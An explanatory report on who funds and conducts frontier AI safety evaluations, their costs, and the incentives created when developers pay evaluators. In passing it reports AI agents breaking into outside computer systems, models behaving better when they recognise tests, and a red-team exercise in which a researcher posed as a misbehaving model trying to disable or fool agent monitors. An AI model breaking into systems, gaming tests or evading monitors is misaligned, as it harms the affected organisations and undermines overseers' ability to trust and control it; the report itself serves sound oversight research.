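# Funding of frontier AI model testing and the incentives it creates

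## Who tests frontier models, and who pays for it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that develop them. A model that can write software for an office may also be able to help someone break into the office's network, and its developer has to test for such an ability because the design alone doesn't show how far it goes. Some testers work for the developer. Others work for outside organisations, called evaluators, which get their money from developers, a small number of philanthropic donors and governments. There is no settled rule for which of these should pay or on what terms, and the terms affect what an evaluator gains or loses by finding a problem.

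### What testing involves

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capabilities. A dangerous capability assessment, for example, measures whether the model could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon, or do so by itself. Other tests look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Evaluators may also review the company and its safety procedures. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, defines safety evaluations more narrowly, as measurements of a model's or system's capabilities or behaviours. This definition excludes reviews of the company, though they raise the same problem of who pays.

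Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. If a model is good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, then test whether the refusals hold. If the model misbehaves, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. Developers usually publish some results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but often give little detail about how the testers reached them.

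A bad result can hold up a valuable product, and the test methods leave the tester a lot of room for judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. A tester who has found nothing alarming after a week must decide whether the model is harmless or the search was too shallow, and there is no agreed standard for deciding. If the tester were slightly reluctant to look further, the report would not show it. Incentives therefore deserve more attention here than in a field with a fixed test protocol.

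### The testers

Developers' own teams test frontier models first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its mitigations, meaning the safeguards against misuse or failure. Outside assessors can complement their work at either stage. Internal teams have the easiest access to the model and the people who built it, but they are also paid by the company whose release they might delay.

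The nonprofit evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce. They are small; METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Commercial evaluators range from start-ups to very large firms. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Accenture, one of the very large firms, is a consulting company that evaluates AI as a sideline.

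Several governments run their own institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. But being a government institute does not guarantee much control over a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten such institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show that it ran any models.

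The type of tester also doesn't reliably show who pays. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union's AI Office among the clients of one research organisation. The charity Founders Pledge granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a volunteer-style group that built a shared data standard for test results, and CAISI, a government body, has adopted that standard. Different people may also write and run a test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from Oxford, distinguishes four ways of getting a test written: by a government alone, by a government with contractors, by a third party on a grant, or by the AI company. In each case, someone else could run the test with money from another source.

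### Four questions

It is more useful, then, to look at the terms of an arrangement than at the label on the tester. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Most of that list, with one addition about the future, fits into four questions that apply to any arrangement:

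- Who pays?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who controls the scope of the test and the publication of its results?
- Does the evaluator's future income depend on what it finds?

Control over an evaluation's scope can matter as much as who pays for it, though public argument tends to focus on payment. Funding an evaluation does not confer that control. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced its assessment to fit, but received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. A larger grant from a donor would not by itself have given SecureBio more time, since only OpenAI could provide the model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts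 whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Evaluators may also worry about future income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC what an auditor might ask after publishing something unflattering: "Is my business going to dry up?" Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own if the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. By that test, a philanthropic grant qualifies, while free usage credits from a provider qualify only in part. This seems right for the length of the grant, but an evaluator in the last year of one may think a good deal about the donor's opinion.

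Evaluators who receive the same fee can work under very different arrangements. Suppose two evaluators, Alder and Birch, each receive $500,000 for testing a model, and the developer provides the money in both cases. The developer chose Alder and will decide after reading its report whether to hire it again for the next model. A public body chose Birch, collects the fee from the developer, and has a second team repeat some of the tests. Birch will get the next assignment unless the second team finds something important that Birch missed.

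Late in the work, both see a faint sign that the model can plan an intrusion into a company's network. Suppose Alder thinks it has a 90% chance of another $500,000 contract if it lets the matter drop and a 50% chance if it confirms the problem. Confirming it would then cost Alder 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000, in expected income. Suppose Birch thinks that letting the matter drop would lower its chance of another assignment by the same 40 percentage points. Dropping it would then cost Birch $200,000 in expected income. The developer has paid both the same amount, but only Birch has a financial incentive to investigate further.

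The case is too simple. Professional testers mostly care whether AI models are dangerous, and Alder would also suffer if it became known for missing problems. Birch's position is flawed too, because an evaluator that loses work only for missed problems has a reason to raise false alarms, unless the second team also checks for those. Still, the numbers show why we can infer so little about an evaluator's incentives from how much it is paid and by whom.

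### What 75 system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) is the broadest count of who tests frontier models and who pays for it. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outside evaluators did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

The same few outside evaluators test models for different developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to test its models. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would occur even if grants were allocated at random, but according to the study, the actual concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. This result does not identify the cause, which may be that only a few donors are interested in the subject,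 or that an evaluator that has won one grant finds the next one easier to get. It also does not show that concentrated funding has changed any finding. However, the loss of one funder could hurt several evaluators at once.

The 68% figure is based only on evaluations that developers chose to cite in the system cards they write, so it would miss any outside test a developer left out. It also counts a quick run of a standard benchmark and a month of probing by specialists as one evaluation each.

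Developers that do much of the testing themselves don't necessarily test thoroughly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 release reports by developers with 248 outside sources, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and finds the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Developers may well take more care over cyberattacks and weapons, which are quite different subjects.

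The funding study covers only what evaluators and funders make public, as it acknowledges, so it misses any undisclosed money. Some gaps are innocent, such as Epoch AI's stated practice that it may omit engagements under $30,000 for simplicity. Others could be larger, such as a confidential contract or free model usage that nobody has priced. The missing money may come mostly from developers, which would make outside testing less independent than it looks, or from many small donors, which would make funding less concentrated than the study suggests. The first seems more likely because the terms of developers' contracts rarely become public, but this is a guess. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest, and wider use of it would make the guess easier to check.

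### The demand created in September 2026

Until recently, a small number of outside testers could meet demand because it came from developers who chose to invite them. That changed within a few weeks. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access close to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

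On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Legal duties are coming more slowly. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

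Embedding requires much more from an evaluator than the usual test does. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have so far given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the internal safeguards are good enough. Working on site would give evaluators richer context and quicker contact with staff, but it would presumably also occupy skilled people for months, in a field that has few of them.

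Contact between outside evaluators and a developer's staff may be a sensitive matter. OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors and will announce details in the coming weeks.

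The pledges and the accord left open how to fund this work. Anthropic pays directly for the work of its first embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It said it was paying in the meantime because the work is urgent. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which plan to try out parts of the embedded role using their own funds.

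## What does a dangerous capability assessment cost?

Evaluators seldom publish the full cost of a dangerous capability assessment, but figures exist for most of its parts. An evaluator has to build tasks, pay for use of the model, measure how people perform on the same tasks, hire specialists, contain the test and pay its own staff. It must pay for model usage, specialists' time and staff time again with each new model, but it can reuse tasks and human comparisons for several models.

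### A mathematics test with published costs

One of the best-documented recent costs is for a test of mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Epoch AI says the compute for this run cost roughly $20,000. It also gave Astra many further attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved problems and more than $220,000 in compute.

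A test of hacking ability works much like a test of proof-writing. In both, the evaluator gives a model a hard problem, software tools and a spending limit, then lets it work unattended for hours.

Failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones. Astra's two solutions in the main run cost $218 and $247, whereas its failed attempts went on until the budget ran out. An evaluator who wants to report that a model can't do something dangerous therefore spends the full budget on every attempt, and a larger budget makes the report more convincing. Costs also vary between attempts at the same problem. Astra disproved one conjecture six times, for between $47 and $271 each time.

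Even the price of the model may be uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the test software metered spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so the attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572. The $20,000 figure seems to be the planned budget, since 68 × $300 is $20,400. At Astra's real prices, the run would have come to about $37,000.

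The compute bill also excludes human work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones and checked the new translations into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. Most translations came from an existing public library, and the computer marked the proofs. First Proof, another mathematics project, used thirty expert referees to mark 39 submissions, and its organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

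### Model usage

Developers charge for use of a model by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. A run of simple tasks costs little, but *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates that a complete run of its AI research tasks costs just over $300 in model usage and $360 in hardware.

 

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine sets of tasks, or less than $2 an attempt. But a single run of GAIA, one of the nine sets, could cost $2,829 on a frontier model.

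Hacking tests need longer attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download.

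One much higher estimate put an attempt by Mythos Preview, a more expensive Anthropic model, at $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this estimate prices every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes. Text the model reads costs $25 per million tokens, with a discount when it rereads earlier work, which makes up much of the input. The cost estimates in *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, assume that 90% of the input gets this discount. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, says Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. That suggests a full attempt costs about $425.

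An evaluator also has to repeat the test. AISI found that Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability, and five attempts would still have had a 17% chance. Ten attempts at $425 each cost $4,250, so repetition is affordable here.

The token limit is harder to choose. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain cost roughly twice as much as the one before.

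Raising the token limit improves results on some tests much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. An evaluator has to pay for a test with a high limit at least once to learn that a lower limit would have been enough.

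### Tasks and human comparisons

Simple tasks are cheap to build. *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates that the 175 office tasks in TheAgentCompany took about 17 hours each to build, which would cost $425 per task at a graduate student's wage of $25 an hour. *SUPER* (2024) paid freelancers $30 to $40 an hour to solve programming tasks taken from research. It spent $6,580 on 50 solutions and kept 45. Experts who can design a realistic attack on a company presumably charge more. AISI uses experts to build its simulated networks, but the cost of one doesn't seem to be public.

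Building tasks is a large expense for METR too. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, said that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work.

METR also had to time people on its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR averages the times of successful attempts, so it needed about two attempts for each usable time. Rein put the cost for the main set of tasks at tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Short comparisons can be much cheaper. *CentaurEval* (2025)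 paid 45 experts about $40 each, or $1,800 in total.

METR can reuse the same human completion times for the next model as long as the tasks stay useful, which may not be long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since August, and published solutions may enter the training data of later models. Evaluators can keep their tasks private, but they still need harder ones once a model solves them all.

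A laboratory trial is different because its participants have to work with the model itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 beginners. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and gave each four hours of training in using AI models. At an assumed $25 an hour, wages for the training would have come to $15,300, before any spending on laboratory space, materials or supervisors. The last participant finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. To test a newer model, the organisers would have to recruit new participants and pay most of these costs again.

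### Staff and secure facilities

The people who design and interpret the tests could often work for a developer instead. METR says it competes directly with developers for staff, and that its recruiting depends partly on fundraising because of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

Much of the evaluators' work has no price per token. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment of internal models at four developers. METR used six sets of standard tasks and eight open-ended challenges, studied how the companies used their models, and sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for weeks. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI model and tried to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents.

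Secure facilities are the hardest part to price. Epoch AI could run its mathematics test cheaply in two software containers without network access. A hacking test needs stronger barriers, as this year's break-ins by AI agents showed, and a biology trial needs a laboratory and safety training. Evaluators don't appear to publish these costs separately.

### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to assess one new model's hacking ability. The evaluator already has 70 short tasks and two simulated networks, and builds ten new tasks that would each take an expert eight hours. The model costs as much per token as Mythos Preview, so with the same mix of tokens it would cost five times AISI's $0.85 per million ($85 for 100 million), or $4.25 per million.

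The budget assumes experts earn $100 an hour and each staff member costs $300,000 a year including overheads, or about $6,000 per working week. A short task uses 12 million tokens on average, roughly what AISI's $10 average implies. The figure for secure hosting is a guess.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | When paid |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Short tasks | 70 tasks × 5 runs × 12 million tokens × $4.25 per million | $17,850 | Each model |
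| Simulated networks | 2 networks × 10 runs × 100 million tokens × $4.25 per million | $8,500 | Each model |
| New tasks, model usage | 10 tasks × 5 runs × 40 million tokens × $4.25 per million | $8,500 | Each model |
| Outside specialists | 15 days × 8 hours × $100 | $12,000 | Each model |
| Staff | 4 people × 6 weeks × $6,000 | $144,000 | Each model |
| Secure hosting | Guess | $10,000 | Each model |
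| Building new tasks | 10 tasks × 40 hours × $100 | $40,000 | Once |
| Human comparison | 10 tasks × 4 people × 8 hours × $100 | $32,000 | Once |
| **Total** | | **$272,850** | |

The first assessment costs about $273,000, and a second model tested on the same tasks would cost about $201,000. Staff costs make up more than half of the total and would still be the largest item at half the assumed salary.

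Model usage costs $34,850, about 13% of the total, but this figure depends heavily on the price per token. The same 8.2 billion tokens would cost about $7,000 at Opus 4.6's average rate and more than $1 million if every token were billed at $125 per million. Developers often give evaluators free usage, which would remove this cost but may make evaluators dependent on them.

The assessment's budget is a much larger share of payroll for a small evaluator than for a large one. At the assumed $300,000 per person, METR's staff of fewer than 50 would cost less than $15 million a year. The assessment would equal about 2% of that $15 million, but 11% of payroll for an evaluator with eight staff. The $63,000 grant that the EvalEval Coalition received would pay for all of the assessment's model usage, but for less than half of its staff time.

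### Longer tasks

The human comparison gets expensive quickly as tasks get longer. The next table varies only the task length, with ten tasks, four people per task and five model runs throughout. It assumes that a model needs 5 million tokens for each hour a person would need, which is the ratio in AISI's 20-hour network.

| Time a person needs per task | Human comparison | Model usage | Together |
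|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | $4,000 | $1,063 | $5,063 |
| 8 hours | $32,000 | $8,500 | $40,500 |
| 40 hours | $160,000 | $42,500 | $202,500 |
| 160 hours | $640,000 | $170,000 | $810,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of building the tasks, which probably also rises with task length. The token ratio is crude, but very long attempts are already common. Attempts in *RecreationWorld* used 23 million to 259 million input tokens on average, depending on the model and operating system.

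Evaluators already need tasks from the lower half of the table. According to METR's progress report, current agents can recreate some complex programs that would take a person weeks. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. If test tasks lengthened at even the seven-month rate, the cost of a human comparison would more than triple each year.

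So far evaluators have mostly avoided paying for human comparisons of that length. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 of their 169 tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR mostly cut off human attempts at about eight hours. AISI based its longer estimates for hacking on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and had few human times for them. The measurements are therefore weakest for the long tasks that matter most for the newest models.

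Long tasks also use up the time available for testing before a release. Opus 4.6's best attempt on AISI's network took around 10 hours, and one of Astra's successful disproofs took 84 hours. An evaluator can run many attempts at once, but SecureBio had only four days with Astra, so an 84-hour attempt would have left it half a day to study the result.

### How cost affects the choice of test

An evaluator that spends $72,000 on creating new tasks and timing people on them can spread the cost over ten models, at $7,200 each. It can't spread the cost of a laboratory trial this way, because each model needs new participants. Donors and governments that want evaluators to cover every major release therefore have a reason to prefer reusable tasks, as do developers that want an answer within two weeks. They would have the same reason even if the funder had no interest in the result.

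Cheap tests can make a model look safer than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change a judgement about risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Even an evaluator with no wish to please the developer can produce a falsely reassuring result by setting the token limit too low. Cheap tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a model may answer written questions about biology very well and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

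Evaluators can save some money without making the test worse. AISI describes an adaptive method in which the evaluator keeps repeating tasks whose results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. In the worked budget, the savings could pay for higher token limits. But the method would mostly reduce spending on model usage, and even halving that spending would lower the total by only about 6%.

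Cost also limits how well anyone can check an evaluator's work. Birch, the imaginary evaluator whose work a second team checks, has a good incentive only where that team can afford to repeat the test. Repeating the 70 short tasks would cost less than $18,000 in model usage, but repeating a trial with 153 people could take months. If Birch's income depended on such checks, it would have the most reason to be careful with the cheap tests, and the scheme's designer would need another way to check the expensive ones.

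## What changes when the developer pays the evaluator?

A developer can afford a $273,000 assessment far more easily than a small nonprofit can, so asking the developer to pay is the obvious way to get more testing done. People reasonably worry that an evaluator will go easy on a paying client. But some of the problems they blame on payment also occur in unpaid engagements, because the developer still controls access to its unreleased models.

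### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is a clear case of auditee-pays, in which the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector. Under the terms announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture as fees.

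The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed pooled or government funding in June, so its call for such funding in the long term isn't just a response to criticism of the contract. But "long-term" could mean two years or ten. The deal isn't exclusive, which may help a little, since Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

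### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
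| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

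The published accounts describe access in detail but apparently don't discuss money. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline. The compensation can be direct payment, free model usage or both, and OpenAI says it never depends on the results. METR presumably declined any cash, since it doesn't take money from AI companies. It is unclear whether the other three accepted any.

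The contracts may explain why evaluators' fees are undisclosed. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and one excerpt makes the terms of the agreement itself confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause might need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee.

### Evaluators that refuse payment

METR gets most of its funding from donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. These limits apply to money, and METR does accept large amounts of free model usage.

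The rule hasn't stopped METR from raising money. CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR is unusually well known, and a new evaluator with eight staff probably couldn't raise as much.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts nothing from others. It never accepts funding that is contingent on the outcome. It discloses in its public reports whether the company paid, so readers can give less weight to a paid report, but they can't tell what SecureBio would have written without the money.

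Refusing payment has not freed METR from constraints on its work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated without payment from OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three initially got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

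METR did not fully control what it published from its assessment of four developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is supposed to get access comparable to an employee's. This is only a promise in an announcement so far, but it suggests that a developer may give more access to a contractor than to an independent nonprofit.

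### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for its development, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. Epoch AI later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the test hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed not to train on them.

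OpenAI's funding could have done harm without changing any of the test's problems. People who saw o3's record score couldn't consider that OpenAI had funded the test and seen much of it beforehand, and the test's designers had agreed to a contract that kept them from telling anyone. Such a confidentiality clause can be more damaging than the payment, because it stops outsiders from taking the payment into account.

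Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists the FrontierMath work and includes a commitment to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. OpenAI has remained a client, and in 2026 it hired Epoch AI to audit FrontierMath's data and supply a verifier for a related set of open problems. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it spends the profits mainly on public research. That seems a good use of the money, but it means the research would lose some funding if a developer took its business elsewhere. A $22.7 million philanthropic grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 should make such a loss easier to bear.

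### How payment can influence an assessment

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get milder reports without anyone changing a finding. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and raise a serious concern in 60% of assessments, while the other half are lenient and do so in 20%. All of them are honest and differ only in how much evidence they require before raising a concern. A developer that picked evaluators at random would receive a serious concern 40% of the time, compared with 20% if it hired only lenient ones.

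Suppose the developer keeps its evaluator after a clean report and picks a random replacement after a serious concern. Strict evaluators raise serious concerns in 60% of assessments and lenient ones in 20%, so strict evaluators are replaced three times as often. In the long run, the developer has a lenient evaluator 75% of the time and receives a serious concern in only 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of assessments. This can happen without the developer intending it, for example if it just finds strict evaluators difficult to work with.

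Selection would work the same way if evaluators were unpaid, because the developer could still decide whom to invite back. Payment adds a reason for an evaluator to change its behaviour to keep its place. Alder, the imaginary evaluator that expected to lose $200,000 by confirming a problem, would get its full $500,000 fee for the current assessment whatever it found. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results would not remove this incentive, because Alder is thinking about the next contract.

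The incentive is stronger for small evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. At $300,000 per person, a $500,000 contract would cover about 21% of the payroll of an evaluator with eight staff, but only about 3% for one with 50. Accenture is far larger and could lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble. Faculty might notice the loss more, especially now that Accenture has invested $1 billion in this line of work. So far, there is much more evidence about the effects of hoping for renewal in auditing and credit rating than in AI testing.

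#### Scope

A developer may influence what an evaluator tests even if it can't influence the results. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and levels of depth most likely to produce meaningful results. This is sensible if the developer wants to find its blind spots, but it lets the developer decide what counts as meaningful.

OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators are fairly narrow. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed, recalled that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company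 over small improvements in access.

Contact with staff is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

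METR takes no money from OpenAI, so payment can't explain METR's narrow scope, but it could make a narrow scope harder to widen. An evaluator with its own funds can follow an unexpected lead as far as its access allows, but a contractor on a fixed fee has to cover the extra cost itself or ask the client for more money, which reveals what the contractor is looking for.

#### Publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let an assessor publish its research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have all published assessments after such a review.

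The definition of confidential information may be more of a problem. It includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released to the public by the proposed publication date. That restriction lapses if an assessor finds nothing alarming and the model goes on sale, but it remains if the assessor finds something so serious that OpenAI keeps the model in-house. The public might then not hear about the alarming result for years. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, though not for trade secrets.

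Some of the contracts also appear to make OpenAI the owner of the work. They call the assessor a "supplier", which either keeps the right to use its results for research or has that right licensed back to it by OpenAI. This is normal when a company buys a service, but an evaluator that wants to inform the public would do better to own its findings.

Apollo obtained better terms in 2026. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can use employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information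 from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These grounds are legitimate but broad, and outsiders would struggle to tell when OpenAI had applied them too loosely.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Internal models are often the newest, so this is a substantial restriction.

#### Other business

An evaluator may also hope to do business with the developer outside the assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other companies deploy AI. If Faculty reported a serious flaw in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, relies on. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with business customers as a strength. That experience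 may well help Faculty spot problems that a research nonprofit would miss, but it also gives Accenture a commercial reason to want favourable findings.

Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their training runs, which looks more like consulting than inspection. If it later had to judge the resulting model, it would partly be judging its own work. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners aren't simply after OpenAI's money, but for another company, the prospect of such a sale could matter much more than any fee.

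### The case for payment

Developers can pay for testing on a scale that few donors could match. Anthropic's $1 billion, if spread evenly over five years, would come to $200 million a year, enough for more than 700 assessments like the imaginary $273,000 one. The field doesn't have the staff to carry out that many. But a contractor that can offer higher salaries might attract people who would otherwise work for a developer, which would ease a staff shortage that free model usage can't solve.

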